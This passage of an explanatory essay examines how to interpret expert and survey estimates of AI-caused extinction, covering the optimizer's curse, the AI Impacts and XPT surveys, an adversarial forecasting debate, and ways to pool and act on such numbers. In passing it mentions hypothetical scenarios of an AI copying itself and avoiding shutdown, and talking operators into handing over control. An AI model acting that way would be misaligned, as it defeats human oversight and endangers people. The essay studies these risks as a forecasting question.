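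The same thing can happen when people choose an option because its risk looks small. A government that compares ten reactor designs and builds the one with the lowest calculated risk should expect that figure to be too low, even if all ten manufacturers were honest. It would have less reason to expect this if it had chosen the design on price.

### Why the top of a list is too high

By contrast, experts are likely to overestimate whichever risk they rank highest. Suppose ten threats each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and experts are equally likely to estimate each one ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 99.9% chance that they overestimate at least one, so the highest estimate will almost certainly be 1%. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

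The blogger titotal applied it to threats to human survival in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). The model has 100 threats, each with a true probability of at least one in 10 million. About ten have a probability above one in a million, and about one has a probability above one in 100,000. An evaluator then estimates each probability with a random error, and about 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the true value.

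In one run, the top threat seemed to have a 6.6% chance of wiping out humanity, but its true chance was about 1 in 5 million. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold. With only ten threats, it was about 1,000-fold. Making the typical error ten times smaller cut the overestimate roughly 100-fold.

These results depend on what the model assumes about the true risks. Under its main settings, there is about a 1-in-1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. Anyone who accepts that has to treat a 5% estimate as almost certainly wrong before hearing the reasons for it. One commenter on titotal's post, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out genuinely dangerous threats by assumption and gives the evaluator no way to learn from evidence. Another, dan.pandori, thought the model's true risks varied too little and its errors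 too much, and that this fully explained the result.

In response to dan.pandori, titotal reran the model with more varied risks and smaller errors. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. titotal defended assuming large errors by pointing out that experts' answers to some survey questions differ by 11 orders of magnitude. But a few confused respondents could produce that gap, since it is between the highest and lowest answers.

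A simpler version shows how much depends on these two spreads. Suppose threats typically have a true risk of around one in a million, and an expert puts one of them at 1%. Suppose both the true risks and the errors follow bell curves on a scale of powers of ten. If the errors typically span a factor of 100 and the true risks only a factor of 10, the best middle estimate for this threat is about 6 in a million, so the expert's 1% is around 1,600 times too high. If we swap the two spreads, the best middle estimate is about 0.16%, and the expert's figure is about six times too high. Nobody knows which case is closer for human extinction, because it has never happened.

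Experts can agree because they share a mistake. In titotal's view, a few early writers on existential risk may have overestimated the danger from AI and passed the error on through a close-knit community. Jack_S replied that people from separate backgrounds had come to worry about AI because they found the arguments convincing. If that is right, their agreement is better evidence that the danger is real. It also matters why a researcher asked about a particular threat. An expert who assesses only one threat hasn't ranked it against others, but the researcher may have chosen it because someone else ranked it highest.

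MaxReith, another commenter, noted that if all the estimates are equally unreliable, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best bet to work on, even though that estimate is too high. If some estimates are less reliable than others, the true order of the threats can differ from the estimated one. In another simulation, titotal gave half the threats errors that typically spanned a factor of 10 and the other half errors that spanned a factor of 100. In the median case, the top threat from the less reliable half seemed 175 times as dangerous as the top one from the more reliable half, but was really about a quarter as dangerous.

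## What experts say about the chance of an AI catastrophe

The best-known expert estimate of the danger from AI is a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. It comes from a survey AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals during the previous year.

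AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but the results don't seem to have appeared. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used human experts' answers from 2023 for its comparison with AI models.

Other well-known estimates come from much smaller groups. In 2022, FRI ran the XPT, a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2023, it arranged a debate between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. In February 2026, leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a meeting on those subjects, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public.

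| Who answered | When | Event | By when | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no limit | 5% |
| 655 other AI researchers | 2023 | The same | within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 other AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | no limit | 10% |
| XPT experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
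| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT experts | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | about 12% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | about 2% |
| 11 concerned participants | 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics | 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |
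| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The highest median is more than 200 times the lowest, partly because the questions differ. The 25% figure is especially easy to misread because that question didn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, and assigned most of their probability to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

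"Disempowerment" is also vague. If AI systems ran the world and billions of people lived comfortably under them, some respondents would call that permanent disempowerment, but it wouldn't count as a collapse in FRI's debate. One of the 59 leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, though not necessarily bad. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of its respondents' 5% estimate is for extinction.

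### Three versions of one question

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a mean probability of 19.4%, while those asked about extinction from AI in general gave 16.2%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the first probability should be no higher than the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

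The time limit had less effect. Researchers who considered only the next 100 years gave a mean estimate of 14.4%. They may think nearly all the danger will come within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the limit.

Answers about dates were even less consistent. Some researchers gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined date across both formats was 2047 for every task, but 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answer to any one question isn't an accurate guide.

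The researchers also disagreed widely. The mean for the general question was more than three times the median because some people gave very high probabilities. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Depending on the version of the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. The figure in a headline like "experts think there is a 5% chance" is therefore the median answer, not a view that most researchers share.

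### Who replied

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Researchers who fear AI may have been keener to take part. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, and only 15% replied, although it paid respondents for their time. The replies alone can't show what the whole group thinks, because the true median would be zero if everyone who didn't reply would have said zero.

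AI Impacts has several reasons to think the missing answers wouldn't have changed the result much:

- The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have been AI safety specialists.
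- The researchers who had given those effects little or very little thought also had a median of 5%.

Some people do refuse because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this might explain about 10% of the refusals, though AI Impacts thinks that unlikely. If the 10% figure is right, all of those people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, then those who refused because of their opinions make up 8.5% of all the researchers. The median for everyone would then be the answer that is now at about the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts says is also 5%.

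Another bias may have lowered the estimate instead. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. So the 5% is probably a fair summary of what AI researchers would have answered in 2023. But they may not be good judges of the question, because they are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

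A larger survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, asked AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Over 4,000 answered, and the existential threat was not the main theme. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people contacted replied. Both surveys could be right despite their apparent conflict, because people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about harms that are already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

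Researchers may have become more worried since then. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But the surveys used different questions, and a researcher could favour a slowdown while still putting the risk at 5%.

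### Groups that select themselves

People who have chosen to get involved with the subject often give much higher estimates. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put almost the same question to the audience of a Harvard talk at which Soares presented the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40 to 60% band before the talk to the 60 to 80% band afterwards. The audience for that book was not typical, and the question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers.

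Of the ten people in the audience who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate after the talk and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show much, but the result fits the idea that people who already know the arguments are harder to persuade.

The 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026 know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but they still disagreed a great deal. Half of their answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The median was 25%, but most people who find the arguments weak will have gone into other work, so that figure doesn't measure how convincing the arguments are to everyone who has studied them.

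A statement by one person is even harder to interpret. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one such figure after the researcher's colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Researchers who speak publicly at such a moment may be more worried than colleagues who stay silent.

AI models give estimates too, and these are surprisingly uniform. Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the models have probably learned from published surveys and are giving a rough average of what people had already written. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to experts, polls, forecasters or similar sources.

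### Two attempts to settle the disagreement

The XPT partly tested whether argument could bring experts and superforecasters closer together. They had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The experts' final median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

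Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about a future so distant that nobody will be able to show them they were wrong. They found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The first finding could also arise without this bias. Someone who thinks that only much more capable systems could threaten humanity should expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary and the rest of the century to be dangerous.

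FRI tried again in 2023 with fewer people. The concerned group were specialists. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent specialists or forecasters in general.

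The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even the concerned group's change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

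Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but they started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as it was for many large mammals when humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

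The participants then looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning whether this had happened would reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap between their estimates by only about 1.2 points on average.

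The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

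We can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the broader list of outcomes. If the yearly risk behind the sceptics' 30% were constant over the 1,000 years, the chance of one of these outcomes before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. So they must expect most of the danger to come later, or to be less final than extinction or permanent collapse.

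The sceptics also took the risk from AI seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as they would to a 25% chance. People with very different beliefs about the probability can therefore want similar precautions.

### The forecasts that have come due

The XPT also included short-range questions, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI advanced faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off.

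| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
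| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results favour the experts, but it is hard to say how strongly. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so the true ratio is much closer to that from a single question.

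The results also cover only how fast AI improves, not what it will do to people. In the 2023 debate, both groups already thought very capable AI was likely by 2100, so evidence of faster progress doesn't directly address most of their disagreement. It matters more to someone whose estimate is low because they think dangerous AI is centuries away.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters but did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields.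 They may have understood AI better, or they may expect rapid progress in whatever field they know, and the results on these questions don't show which.

Across all the questions that had come due, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts. It seemed slightly better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule.

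The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This limits what we can learn about catastrophes from their success, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction every year until the year it happened.

FRI had hoped to use accuracy on the short-range questions to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, and all the correlations were close to zero. With only 38 questions, however, the comparison could easily have missed a modest link between accuracy and worry. For now, neither the superforecasters' general record nor the experts' better forecasts of AI progress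 is a good enough reason to choose 0.38% over 3%, or the reverse.

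## Correcting a stated probability of AI catastrophe

The AI experts in the XPT gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. There are good reasons both to lower and to raise that figure, but very little evidence about how far to move it.

### Putting 3% through the checks

The 3% is a stated belief, not a worst case, but it covers only extinction. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to 5,000 people or fewer, according to *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). The same experts gave 12% for an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Someone who quotes 3% as the chance of "an AI catastrophe" may therefore understate the experts' estimate by a factor of four.

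The figure is also old and not very stable. The experts gave it in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Their median had been 6% before they discussed the question with anyone, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris.

The next table shows which way each of the other checks would move the 3%.

| Check | Effect on the 3% | How strong | Source of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has experienced the event | Raises it | Unknown | Laboratory, mostly students |
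| Experts may have missed some routes to disaster | Raises it | Unknown for AI | Laboratory, and accidents at reactors |
| The question asked for a percentage | Lowers it | 600,000-fold for the public, untested on experts | Public |
| The question named a cause | Lowers it | Up to twofold | AI researchers |
| Experts' record with other hazards | Either | No consistent factor | Experts in other fields |
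| AI has advanced faster than forecast | Raises it | Probably less than fourfold | Experts and superforecasters |
| The reasoning may be badly flawed | Either | To about 2% or 5% in the earlier example | Calculation |
| AI may get attention because its estimate is high | Lowers it | Eightfold to nearly 4,000-fold | Calculation |
| The participants chose to take part | Either | Unknown | Experts and superforecasters |

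Multiplying these factors together would be a mistake, since several may describe the same error. For example, noise in the answers contributes to both the effect of the percentage scale and the optimizer's curse. The range for the optimizer's curse comes from applying the earlier bell-curve example to 3%. That example assumed that threats typically have a risk of about one in a million, which is what people disagree about.

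It is hard to judge how the mix of participants affected the medians. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out. Effective altruists tend to worry about AI, which suggests that the experts' median is too high. But Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters declined because they didn't think the risks were real, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% may be too high as well.

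### Small percentages and larger ones

Imprecise thinking can easily produce an answer of 3%, but not one of 25%. Suppose someone thinks the risk is practically zero, but their answer drifts towards 50% because they find the question hard. The answer has to drift only 6% of the way to reach 3%, but 20% of the way to reach 10% and half the way to reach 25%.

An answer of 10% or 25% is not very low, and if it is wrong, the mistake is probably in the expert's reasons. The expert may have accepted a bad argument, or may belong to a group that people join because they are worried. The question may also have been broader, as it was for the leaders who gave a median of 25% in 2026.

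Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that even answers as low as 5% are confused attempts to express a tiny number. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, so if those who said 5% meant almost nothing, there would be a strange gap in opinion between almost nothing and 10%.

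This argument is good but not conclusive. Lina Khan's optimistic "15%" shows that a person can use a fairly large number to mean a small risk. People who mostly see percentages in election polls and weather forecasts may think of 5% as about as low as percentages go.

Grace also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who hadn't. If the percentage scale were inflating their answers, one might expect careful thought to lower them. But people who find a danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide this effect.

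### The format objection

Dividing the experts' 3% by 600,000, the factor by which the public's answer fell when the question changed, would give 1 in 20 million.

The factor of 600,000 can't be a general correction, because it gives absurd results for other risks. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters both gave a median of about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes other than disease by 2100. Dividing that by the factor gives 1 in 15 billion. At that rate, humanity could expect to survive asteroids and volcanoes for over a trillion years, about 85 times the age of the universe.

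The 0.004% also shows that both groups could use very small numbers when answering in percentages. For a lesser natural disaster, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* lists medians of 0.09% for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters.

A critic can reply that the risk of natural extinction is much easier to estimate. Scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and how long species tend to last, so a forecaster can take a very low probability from a base rate, but AI catastrophe has no base rate. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, similarly finds that the risk from outside threats such as asteroids is extremely low and can be estimated from fairly solid data, while estimates for unprecedented technologies depend mainly on experts' subjective judgement. Without a base rate,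 an expert may fall back on a number that merely sounds low, such as 3%.

But the participants also gave tiny probabilities where they had no base rate. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from an engineered disease was 0.01%. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%. If the experts had spread their 3% evenly over the century, they would have given about 0.3% for 2030. So they seem to have been able to give a small probability for AI extinction when they believed it was that unlikely.

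That makes it hard to defend dividing these experts' estimates by many thousands, but a smaller correction is still possible. Dividing by ten would turn 3% into 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' figure.

### Reasons the 3% may be too low

The laboratory result may not apply to AI experts, because they mostly rely on arguments about future systems. Some might still take comfort from the years without a disaster, as people in the laboratory do when they have never seen the rare event, but those years are almost no evidence. If the risk of extinction is 3%, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, it is about 0.04% a year, so each year has a 99.96% chance of passing without extinction.

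Experts may also fail to imagine how a disaster could happen, as the car mechanics did with their incomplete fault tree. Some XPT participants imagined an AI that talked the operators of critical systems into handing over control, and others imagined one that cooled the planet to make its computers run faster. If an expert reached 3% by adding up such stories, the total leaves out any route nobody thought of. But people can also overestimate a threat because they fail to imagine how others would respond to it, as some forecasters of the Ebola epidemic seem to have done.

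The third reason is that AI has advanced faster than either group in the XPT expected. To see how much this matters, we can split the risk into two parts:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(extinction if there is powerful AI)

If only powerful AI could cause extinction, the probability of extinction from AI is the chance that powerful AI is built multiplied by the chance that it then causes extinction. Faster progress mainly raises the first chance, which many people already thought was high. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate put it at 90%, and raising that to 100% would move their estimate of existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

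When the researchers asked the XPT's superforecasters to suppose that human-level AI, or AI with a similarly large effect on the world, would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction more than quadrupled, to 1%. Faster AI progress could therefore close a good part of the gap between them and the experts, though the test scores so far don't establish that such AI will arrive by 2070.

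The second part depends on what people and governments do with powerful AI and on how the AI behaves. In the XPT, the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. Karger sees this difference as a key reason for their disagreement. People who agree that AI will soon pass every exam can still disagree about whether it will transform the economy in a few years or over many decades, which would leave time for regulation.

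Early arrival could raise the second part by leaving less time to learn how to control AI. But it could also lower that part by alarming people sooner, which is roughly why three of the concerned participants in the 2023 debate reduced their estimates.

Evidence of dangerous behaviour would move the sceptics much more than high test scores would. They said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar body found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, which is partly why the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, expected the answer to close so little of the gap between the groups.

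### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. They don't object to researchers making the estimates or companies using them. But they think a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that nobody can justify 3% or any other figure.

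They consider three ways to defend a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent AI. An astronomer can combine the observed frequency of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster has a good record.

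Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record can't help correct a stated probability of AI catastrophe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tail risks.

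This overstates the difficulty, because their calculation is for two forecasters who answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them much more equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, and weather forecasters can collect that many. Researchers could therefore find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether they exaggerate the risk of AI catastrophe.

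Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone with a wide range of estimates has a reason to choose one near the top.

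The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the best answer under the logarithmic rule is the average, about 0.5%. That is near the top of the range on a scale of powers of ten, but it is the correct probability given those beliefs.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay replied that the estimates could be too low as well as too high, so governments should also check that their policies would be good enough if the risk is high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk, if forecasts in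 this area are so unreliable.

Grace's defence of the surveys starts from a similar point, that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to hurry or regulate a technology is a bet on the future. Without a good model, AI Impacts would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The surveys also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. But Grace calls the numbers rough estimates and says the right response to them is often urgent further study.

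Karger and colleagues, who include Philip Tetlock, want to keep using numerical probabilities but improve how researchers get them. They propose asking about chains of earlier events that would make a catastrophe more or less likely, so that some of the forecasts can be checked within a few years. They would also test forecasts for consistency, for example by checking whether someone's probability of a war anywhere in the world is lower than the total of their probabilities for each region.

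Reciprocal scoring is a proposed method for questions that nobody can settle in time. It rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another team of skilled forecasters. Its proponents argue that the best way to do this is to work out the most reasonable answer, because the other team will be doing the same. In the XPT, which used a version of the method, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities for every risk. This is a mild reason to lower the 3%. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that if there is little evidence to find, forecasters may copy the last published median. Reciprocal scoring also can't expose a mistake that both teams share.

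Karger also compares these forecasts with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have repeated for decades. Even if a method always gives answers five times too high, repeating it can show whether experts are becoming more worried.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "the median expert said 3%" doesn't justify a costly restriction. A government should ask for the experts' reasons and judge those. But a government that rejects a precaution as too expensive has in effect decided that the risk is below some level, even if it refuses to use a number. Stating that level at least allows other people to challenge it.

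### Three ways to pool the same answers

Surveys appear to disagree partly because researchers combine the answers in different ways. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.001%, 0.1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 8.6% and the median is 3%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. Converting the result back to a probability gives 0.68%.

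The next table shows what happens to each average if one expert gives a different answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6% | 3% | 0.68% |
| The highest answer is 90%, not 30% | 20.6% | 3% | 1.2% |
| The lowest answer is 1 in a billion, not 0.001% | 8.6% | 3% | 0.11% |
| The lowest answer is 0% | 8.6% | 3% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, and the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest. Grace suspects that many survey answers of 0% or 1% stand for tiny fractions. Replacing them with the right fractions would leave the median at 5% and hardly change the mean, but it could greatly lower the geometric mean. In the XPT, seven of the 163 people who answered the question about AI extinction said exactly 0%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, omitted such answers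 from its averages. Including them would have made the geometric mean zero, but omitting them removes the least worried people.

The best method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct probability to act on. If all five are making noisy estimates from the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median suits cases where some answers may be mistakes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it beat individual forecasts on the XPT's short-range questions by about one standard deviation. None of these methods can remove an error that most of the experts share.

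### When a correction changes the decision

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would remove a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 units. If the probability of the loss is p, the expected benefit is p × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100p units, so the measure is worth its cost if p is above 1%.

| Estimate | Expected benefit | Worth 1 unit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, the 2026 leaders | 25 | Yes |
| 25% cut to a fifth | 5 | Yes |
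| 3%, the XPT experts | 3 | Yes |
| 3% cut by half | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3% cut to a fifth | 0.6 | No |
| 0.38%, the XPT superforecasters | 0.38 | No |
| 0.38% doubled | 0.76 | No |
| 0.38% tripled | 1.14 | Yes |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians give opposite answers, so here it matters which is closer to the truth. Someone who found them equally credible would act on their average, 1.7%, and pay for the measure. To reject it, they would have to be more than 76% sure that the superforecasters were right. (This assumes that one of the two figures is correct. Karger warns that the truth could lie outside both.)

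Halving the 3% or doubling the 0.38% doesn't change whether the measure is worth its cost. Finding out how well the measure works may be more useful. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10%, and neither XPT group's median is that high.

It also helps to know which precautions the experts assumed. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid, but AI risk has no such natural baseline. If the experts gave 3% because they expected safety work to halve the risk, a minister who cancelled that work because 3% seemed low would, by their estimate, raise the risk to 6%.

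The calculation also requires the loss to be finite. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. The threshold then falls almost to zero, so even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify nearly any expense.

Karger advises people to try both 0.3% and 3% in their calculations and see whether the conclusion changes. It did for the economist Matt Clancy, whose estimate of the value of scientific research depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. But for many measures the choice won't matter. If the safety measure cost a tenth of a unit, it would be worth buying at any risk above 0.1%, which includes both medians, and if it cost 5 units, it wouldn't be worth buying at either.
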